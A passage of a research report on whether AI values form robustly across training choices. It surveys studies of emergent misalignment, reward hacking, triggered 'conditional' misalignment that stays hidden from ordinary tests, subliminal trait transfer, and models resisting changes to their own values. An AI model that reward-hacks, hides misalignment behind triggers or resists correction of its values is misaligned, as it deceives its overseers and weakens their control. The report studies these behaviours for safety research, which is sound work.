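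Even a successful comparison would support a fairly modest conclusion. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that Steel's central theorem lets us infer that a cause has a positive effect in a target population, provided that the mechanism works without interference in at least some members of that population and that it has no opposing effects. If we could apply this to values, we might conclude that rewarding kindness makes some machines kinder, but they could still be much less kind than people. Russo also objects that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results, so learning that the effect exists does not establish how it comes about.

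Khosrowi has a more serious objection for anyone who wants to predict the values of future AI systems. When researchers studied aflatoxin, people had already eaten contaminated food, and those exposed had more liver cancer. Researchers had to determine whether aflatoxin was responsible, since many of those people also had hepatitis B, another major cause. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Predictive extrapolation concerns an intervention that has not yet happened in the target, so researchers cannot yet compare its later effects. He argues that the kind of statistical data economists prefer cannot then show whether the populations are similar enough, and that economists may need qualitative evidence.

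A company that has not yet trained a system is in the predictive situation. It can first train and examine a smaller system, which economists can seldom do with a country. But it then has to extrapolate from the smaller system to the larger one, so it faces the circle again, though the extrapolation is probably shorter.

### Rival accounts of how human values form

Pope advises developers to reproduce the process that forms human values instead of copying the values directly. To do this, developers have to know which parts of human development to reproduce, and researchers disagree about which parts matter.

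In his 2023 interview on AXRP, Pope divided people's values into a tendency to think of certain plans and a set of preferences between the plans that come to mind. As an example of the first, people asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters rescuing her, and hardly anyone thinks of an explosion that throws out her body. Both parts have counterparts in artificial networks, which can generate options and score them. Pope also welcomed a method that gives a language model feedback on human preferences throughout its initial training, because people receive rewards throughout their lives.

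Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks values are mainly social and linguistic. On his account, a child's brain learns to predict what people around her say and do, including what they call fair, brave or selfish. Approval and disapproval then attach to these concepts. Innate rewards strongly influence someone who is hungry or in danger, but they give little guidance to someone well fed and safe, who relies instead on her culture's norms. Millidge considers much of this speculative. If he is right, developers most need to reproduce exposure to human language and culture, together with training that makes the system act on the value concepts it learns.

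Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns as the brain does, gives reward circuitry a larger role. In his model, the cortex learns almost everything from scratch, while innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what feels good or bad. Some of these circuits produce social drives, such as a desire to be liked and a tendency to be moved by other people's feelings. A brain-like AI without such drives could understand human morality very well without wanting to follow it.

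All three accounts include both learning and reward, so they overlap a good deal, but they differ on learners outside the human range. The table gives predictions that seem to follow from each account, although none of the three researchers put them in this form.

| Account | Learns from human language but has no innate social drives | Has human social drives but no language or culture |
|---|---|---|
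| Pope | Values depend on which thoughts its training rewards | Becomes attached to whatever its drives reward |
| Millidge | Has human-like concepts of value, and may act on them after suitable training | Has basic wants but few distinctively human values |
| Byrnes | Understands human values but has no innate motive to share them | Has some basis for caring about others but lacks many learned norms |

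Current language models resemble the learner in the first column, but they are an imperfect test of Byrnes's account. A system that imitates human writing may act kindly because the writers had social drives, even if it has none itself. His prediction is clearer for an agent that learns mostly from its own rewards.

We can hardly choose between these accounts using ordinary human evidence, because nearly everyone has innate drives, learns from reward and grows up with other people. Unusual cases help a little. Added vasopressin receptors made meadow voles prefer their partners without any language or culture, which fits Byrnes's emphasis on innate circuits, but a vole's bond is weak evidence about where a sense of fairness comes from. Blind children seem to use language to make up for the faces they cannot see, which fits Millidge's account.

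Years of moral teaching had little effect on the two adults with prefrontal damage from infancy, so exposure to a culture's values is evidently not enough to instil them. This is consistent with Millidge's view, because he thinks the prefrontal cortex connects value concepts to plans and would expect early damage there to be serious. Pope could say that the two adults had trouble learning from consequences, and Byrnes that they lacked a working connection between social drives and behaviour.

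The accounts disagree about which features of the learning process can change without changing the resulting values. If Millidge is right, a machine with an unfamiliar architecture might acquire human-like values from human text, and a perfect copy of the brain might not acquire them in isolation. If Byrnes is right, P5 is false for large changes to the source of reward, at least in brain-like systems. On Pope's account, the machinery can vary a lot, but the pattern of rewards matters. None of the three accounts supports P5 for every feature of the learning process.

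### How far the human evidence should move us

Bayes' rule gives a way to see what the human evidence can and cannot settle. Consider three hypotheses about value formation. It could be robust everywhere, robust only near humans, or fragile everywhere. Let the evidence be that ordinary differences between people's learning processes have little effect on their values, described coarsely. For each hypothesis *H*:

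P(*H* | evidence) = P(evidence | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(evidence)

Suppose the three hypotheses start out equally likely and give the evidence probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05. Because the starting odds are equal, we can divide each number by their sum, 1.90, to get the updated probabilities of the hypotheses, which are 0.50, 0.47 and 0.03.

The evidence nearly eliminates the hypothesis that value formation is fragile everywhere. It barely separates the other two hypotheses, "robust everywhere" and "robust only near humans", because both predict it. The odds between them have moved only from 1 to about 1.06. The probability of "robust everywhere" has risen from 0.33 to 0.50, but this is not substantial support for P5, because nearly all of the increase comes from the elimination of the fragile hypothesis, and "robust only near humans" has gained almost as much.

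These probabilities are invented, so the table shows what happens when they change.

| Probability of the evidence if values are robust everywhere / only near humans / nowhere | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.47 / 0.03 |
| 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.49 / 0.49 / 0.03 |
| 0.95 / 0.45 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| 0.95 / 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.38 / 0.21 |

The second row applies to someone who thinks natural selection made human value formation robust across the range of human brains. That person should consider the human evidence equally likely whether or not the robustness extends beyond that range.

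In the third row, the evidence favours robustness everywhere by about two to one. A defender of P5 could argue for this on the grounds that if robustness has a limit, it would be a coincidence for the limit to lie just beyond the most unusual people. The argument has some force, especially if the people studied include some who differ from others as much as hemispherectomy patients do. But the limit could lie anywhere in the wide gap between those people and the machines we want to predict, and selection would make a limit just beyond the human range less of a coincidence.

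The fourth row applies if the evidence is weaker than it looks and doesn't rule out even the fragile hypothesis. If we describe values so coarsely that almost everyone counts as alike, or measure learning rates so badly that no effect could show up, we might well see the same results even if value formation were fragile.

The starting odds matter too. A sceptic about P5 might begin with 10% on robust everywhere, 80% on robust only near humans and 10% on fragile everywhere. Using the original probabilities, she would end up with about 12%, 88% and 1%, so she can accept all the human evidence and hardly change her mind about P5.

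Studying more people adds little evidence that values are robust everywhere. Ten independent findings that each favoured this hypothesis by 0.95 to 0.90 would together favour it by about 1.7 to 1, and these findings are not independent. Once we know that values are robust among the people studied so far, both hypotheses lead us to expect the same of the next ordinary person, so studying that person gives us almost no evidence for one over the other.

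A learner outside the human range could provide much more evidence. Suppose researchers built one that differed greatly from people in its architecture and source of reward, and it still acquired the values they were looking for. If that result had a probability of 0.8 under robustness everywhere, 0.2 under robustness only near humans and 0.05 under fragility, the probabilities of these three hypotheses would change from the original 0.50, 0.47 and 0.03 to about 0.81, 0.19 and less than 0.01.

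## Experiments that vary the training of artificial learners

AI developers routinely build learners outside the human range. In 2023, Pope argued that machine learning tolerates a lot of variation. Developers can double the size of a model or its training data, or change its hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), and the result often works fine. A rocket would be less likely to work if its fuel tanks were doubled in size.

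Pope was answering Yudkowsky's comparison of alignment to rocket science, and "works" most naturally refers to capability. A developer who doubles a model's size checks that it still predicts text and solves problems. Those checks reveal little about the model's values, just as testing an accountant's arithmetic reveals little about whether the accountant embezzles. Pope's observation might also be true of values, but that needs separate evidence, and researchers have since collected a good deal, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

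### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

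The result depended on what the request implied about the code. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for teaching purposes. Giordani calculated the direction in which each example would change a model's weights. These directions were often similar for examples from the same set, and often unrelated or opposite for examples from different sets.

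Later studies reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that between 17% and 35% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject, whereas fine-tuning on good answers rarely produced misaligned ones. These percentages measure what the models said rather than how they acted. Researchers typically ask a few open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and have another language model grade the replies.

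This result does not directly contradict P5, though it looks bad for robustness. Betley and colleagues changed the training data, which is a machine's experience, and the response function holds experience fixed. The result does count against the separate hope that a narrow bad lesson will have only a narrow effect.

It is also unclear whether the model acquires new values or loses old ones. Giordani compared three versions of one of Alibaba's Qwen models: one before it was trained to be a safe assistant, one after, and one fine-tuned on insecure code. The first and third gave similar probabilities to a sentence about wanting to kill dangerous humans, and the second gave it a much lower one. Giordani concludes that fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment. If so, we learn more from these experiments about how firmly the last stage of training fixes a model's behaviour than about how values form.

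*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same change in their internal activity. Many kinds of bad training may activate a malicious character that the model had already learned from human text. If so, small amounts of data can change the outcome, but only a few outcomes are easy to reach.

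Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers about how robust a change is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and further training on risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

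The choice of test questions matters at least as much. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It also behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

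They found the same with mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 25% were when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not reliably remove this hidden misalignment. Someone who tested these models only on ordinary questions would have concluded that their values were robust to the bad data.

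### Reward hacking and what the learner is told

Somebody wrote the bad examples used in the insecure-code experiments. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied a case closer to learning from reward. Their model learned reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the developers did not intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Broad misalignment followed, although nobody had trained the model to be malicious.

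Anthropic also used a remedy called inoculation prompting, which adds to the training instructions a statement that reward hacking is allowed. Reward hacking is then compatible with being a well-meaning assistant. Similarly, a child whose family praises her for bluffing at cards need not become a liar, because she knows the rules allow it.

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on models they fine-tuned, and it prevented misalignment on standard questions. But prompts that resembled the inoculation statement could still bring misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

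The success of inoculation fits shard theory quite well, under which the same reward for the same action can have different effects depending on how the learner understands it. But it also makes a claim of robustness harder to state, because a developer could keep the architecture, learning rate and reward the same and still get different values by changing a sentence in the instructions.

### Traits that pass through strings of numbers

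Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed everything except numbers from the output and fine-tuned a second model on what remained. The second model became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. Such traits did not pass between models with different starting points.

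If the student and teacher models begin with the same weights, a change to the student's weights that helps it imitate the teacher's numbers can also move it towards the teacher's preferences. The same numbers need not have this effect if the two models begin with different weights, so what the student learns from the data depends partly on its initial weights.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect also depends heavily on a hyperparameter. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a set of adjustments to add to them. Its rank limits how complex the adjustments can be. Without fine-tuning, the Qwen model in their experiment mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about its favourite animal. After learning from a wolf-loving teacher, it gave these results:

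| LoRA rank | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 256 | 22.0% |

This is a rare case where researchers have measured part of a response function for a preference. Between ranks 2 and 32, the figure rises by about 12 percentage points on average each time the rank doubles. Extending that trend to rank 256 gives 87%, about four times the true figure. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

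They concluded that subliminal learning is fragile. It usually weakened or vanished when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training, and the best LoRA rank varied by animal. A favourite animal is also a trivial preference, and the test only asked the model to name one. Still, a developer would normally treat LoRA rank as a technical detail, so the experiment is a small counterexample to the idea that such details don't affect preferences.

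More serious traits can pass in this way too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using a misaligned teacher to train a student on harmless prompts. The student started with the weights the teacher had before it became misaligned. In the first method, the student imitated the teacher's written answers. In the second, it matched the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. In the third, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher scored only the words the student had chosen.

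The student acquired misalignment from the teacher under all three training methods, and more of it under the last two. With the same teacher, changing the prompts and answers changed how much misalignment the student acquired. The teacher determined which kinds of task the misalignment appeared in most. The training method and data therefore affected the strength of the misalignment more than its pattern across tasks, which was partly robust, though not in a reassuring way.

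### The same lesson for different models

To learn about P5, we would prefer to keep the data fixed and change the learner. Domingues and colleagues came fairly close. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets known to cause misalignment, with the same settings throughout, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Let *r* be the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards. Their score is:

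susceptibility = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves whenever it can. If a model deceives in 20% of cases before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, it scores 0.5.

| Model | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
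| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of weights. Size had no clear relation to susceptibility. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the effect.

The same fine-tuning therefore had very different effects on different models, but it is hard to say why, because the models differ in their original training data, earlier safety training and architecture all at once. The most resistant model has the least conventional architecture, combining a transformer (the usual design for language models) with a different design called Mamba. This might explain its resistance, but the researchers used LoRA, which left much of the Mamba part unchanged, so the fine-tuning may just have had less effect on it. The most susceptible model lost nearly seven percentage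 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

The study also shows that a coarse score can hide differences in values. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions that most researchers use. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception.

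Reward models allow a cleaner comparison. Developers train them to predict which answers people will prefer, then use them to train other systems. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. Those based on Llama favoured words about agency (roughly, achievement and getting things done), while those based on Gemma favoured words about communion (roughly, warmth and connection). The difference remained when the human preference data and the fine-tuning procedure were identical, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the original language models, so the later training had not erased differences that were already there.

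Some settings seem to make little difference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules. Runs that had learned the bad advice equally well did not differ meaningfully in how misaligned they were in general. Misalignment depended mainly on how well the model had learned the data. This supports robustness to the schedule, for one model and one data set. Such robustness is not always good, since every schedule here led to the same bad result.

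*Value Drifts* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on example answers largely sets the opinions a model expresses, and that further training on commonly used human preference data barely changes them. When the researchers built preference data with a much wider gap between the values in the preferred and rejected answers, the later training overrode the earlier values, and the result depended on the algorithm. A developer who had tried only the common data might have concluded, because of range restriction, that the choice of algorithm was unimportant.

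### Evidence that models converge

The best-known evidence for convergence is Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² that best fitted the answers. Under their model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

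P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_*x* − μ_*y*) / √(σ_*x*² + σ_*y*²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x*'s utility is one unit higher than *y*'s and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data are the main cause. If they are right, the result fits Pope's view that data matter more than the details of the learning process, but it does not show what would happen without the shared data.

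Measurement error may explain part of the trend. The less capable models' answers were less decisive and contradicted each other more often, and noisy answers make any two models look less alike. If two models have identical underlying preferences and our estimates of each have a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the estimates is 0.5. Raising the reliability to 0.9 raises the expected correlation to 0.9, although the preferences haven't changed.

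A more basic problem is that models can converge on values that few people would endorse, while P5 requires them to converge on values close to people's. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had ten leading models choose between responses to 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The value profiles of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.99, and the models' average profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average for 47 people. Taken at face value, these results are strong evidence that the models have human-like values.

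But a profile reduces thousands of choices to ten broad values of the kind Schwartz studied, so two models could disagree about many dilemmas and still have nearly the same averages. The values that models endorsed on a questionnaire matched their choices in the dilemmas only weakly, and the same was true of the people. The choices were also answers to written questions, so they may not show what a model would do when it could act.

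Other comparisons find more disagreement. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short moral stories that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models gave care and fairness more weight, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity, than the Americans did. But models from different companies differed systematically in how they weighted these concerns. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared 23 models and found that neither size, family nor order of release was enough to predict a model's stated priorities.

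These findings are compatible if models agree about broad priorities but differ in how they balance them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a similar mixture. Successive generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama models gave increasingly concentrated value judgements, but the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant moved different models in different directions.

Convergence across random seeds is a more limited but cleaner test. A seed fixes the chance events in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) put three starting models through five sequences of later training, with 11 mixtures of data that favoured one or the other American political party to different degrees. Three seeds gave the same general pattern, in which the model's answers were more imbalanced than the data. The exact scores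 varied less between seeds under some training methods than others.

Random seeds matter more for some other outcomes. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the word predictions of larger models trained with different seeds became more similar again late in training, whereas those of smaller models never did. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that some cognitive biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Neither study measured values, but both are reasons not to judge a learning process from a single run.

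Very few of these studies measured conduct. *Value Leakage* (2026) did, by giving models a task that would lead to a donation and counting how many times they tried to complete it. The number of attempts depended on who would receive the money. This is closer to a value as this report defines it, because a preference affected what the models did when nobody was asking about preferences.

### Range restriction among AI models

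Nearly all the models in these experiments are transformers that learned from human writing, mostly on the web, and then went through similar training to become assistants. Many also learn from the output of other models. They differ from people in more ways than people differ from each other, but they are similar enough to one another that comparing 23 of them covers only a narrow range of artificial learners.

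Companies also select models by their values. They test a model before release and usually train it further if it praises dictators or helps with crimes. The models that outsiders can compare have therefore been selected partly for giving acceptable answers. Like other selection on the outcome, this can make the learning process look less important than it is.

The evidence for sensitivity comes from the same narrow group, but if a small change in the learning process has a large effect on some value, then value formation is not robust to that change, whatever happens in learners that differ more. Finding the same values in any number of similar models, however, cannot establish that a very different learner would share them. So far, the clearest counterexamples to robustness concern fairly minor preferences, such as a liking for wolves, while the alarming results mostly come from changes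 to the data.

Agents that learn from reward alone are largely missing from this evidence, although they are among the learners for which P5 is most doubtful. Language models learn from human writing, so they cannot stand in for these agents.

### A better test

A factorial experiment varies several features of training and tests every combination. None of the studies above does this for the features that matter most to P5. Domingues and colleagues come closest, with eight models and 13 data sets, but they trained each combination only once. If one data set had an unusually large effect on one model, they could not tell whether the model and data set interact or whether the result of that run was due to chance.

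Suppose researchers build small agents that live in a simulated village. Each agent starts with random weights, so it has no hidden history of reading the web. It first learns to predict recordings of village life and then acts there and learns from reward. The researchers use two settings of each feature:

| Feature | Setting −1 | Setting +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (*A*) | Transformer | Recurrent network, which processes events one at a time |
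| Source of reward (*R*) | Food the agent collects | Approval from human raters |
| Learning rate (*L*) | Low | Ten times higher |
| Data (*D*) | Recordings of scripted characters | Recordings of people playing the characters |

There are 16 combinations. With five seeds for each, the researchers train 80 agents.

To measure one value, the experimenters put each agent in 1,000 situations that never occurred in its training. In each situation, another character drops some food without noticing, and the agent can return it or eat it. The score *Y* is the percentage of situations in which the agent returns the food. The score measures conduct, so the agent doesn't need language. Because misalignment can depend on the context, some of the situations should resemble the training and others should not. A full study would also measure several other values and check that an agent that eats the food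 understands whose it is.

The results can be described by:

*Y* = *m* + *aA* + *rR* + *lL* + *dD* + interactions + seed variation

The average is *m*, and each small letter is half the difference between the two settings of a feature. Because the experiment has the same number of agents at every setting, each term contributes the square of its coefficient to the variance. The following results are invented and have a standard deviation of 3 between seeds.

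| Source of variation | Coefficient | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Source of reward | 6 | 36 | 41% |
| Learning rate | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Data | 5 | 25 | 28% |
| Architecture × source of reward | 4 | 16 | 18% |
| Other interactions | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Seed | | 9 | 10% |

The effect of architecture depends on the source of reward. When the reward is approval, recurrent networks return the food 10 percentage points more often than transformers, and when the reward is food, they return it 6 points less often. These differences partly cancel, so recurrent networks return the food only 2 points more often on average, and architecture by itself accounts for 1% of the variance. An experiment with only one source of reward would have missed the reversal.

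The shares of variance also depend on the settings. If the researchers had made one learning rate a thousand times the other, instead of ten times, learning rate might have accounted for much more of the variance, as we would expect from Lewontin's argument about genes and environments. They should therefore report differences in points and decide in advance the largest difference they would call small, say 5 points.

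Five seeds may be too few to rule out a difference of more than 5 points between two architectures. When everything else is held fixed, the researchers have only five agents of each architecture to compare, and the margin of error is about 4 points, so the observed difference would have to be below about 1 point. With 20 seeds, or 320 agents in total, the margin would be about 2 points, and an observed difference of up to 3 points would be small enough.

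People should play the same game for comparison. If people returned the food 70% of the time and every agent returned it 20% of the time, the features varied in the experiment would have almost no effect on the agents' behavior, but the agents would not have human-like values. Something all the agents share, in their learning process or their experience, would explain why they differ from people.

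P5 would gain real support if architecture, source of reward and learning rate each changed the score by less than 5 points in every combination, and if the agents that learned from people's recordings behaved much like people. A large effect of data would not count against P5, because it is about the learning process. The support would be stronger if this held for several values and for larger agents.

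A large effect of the source of reward would count against P5, as would an interaction like the one in the table. If architecture and learning rate made little difference under either source of reward, a narrower version of P5, limited to those two features, could still hold. That would fit Pope's account. Large differences between seeds would count against even the narrower version, because two agents with the same architecture, reward, learning rate and data could end up with different values.
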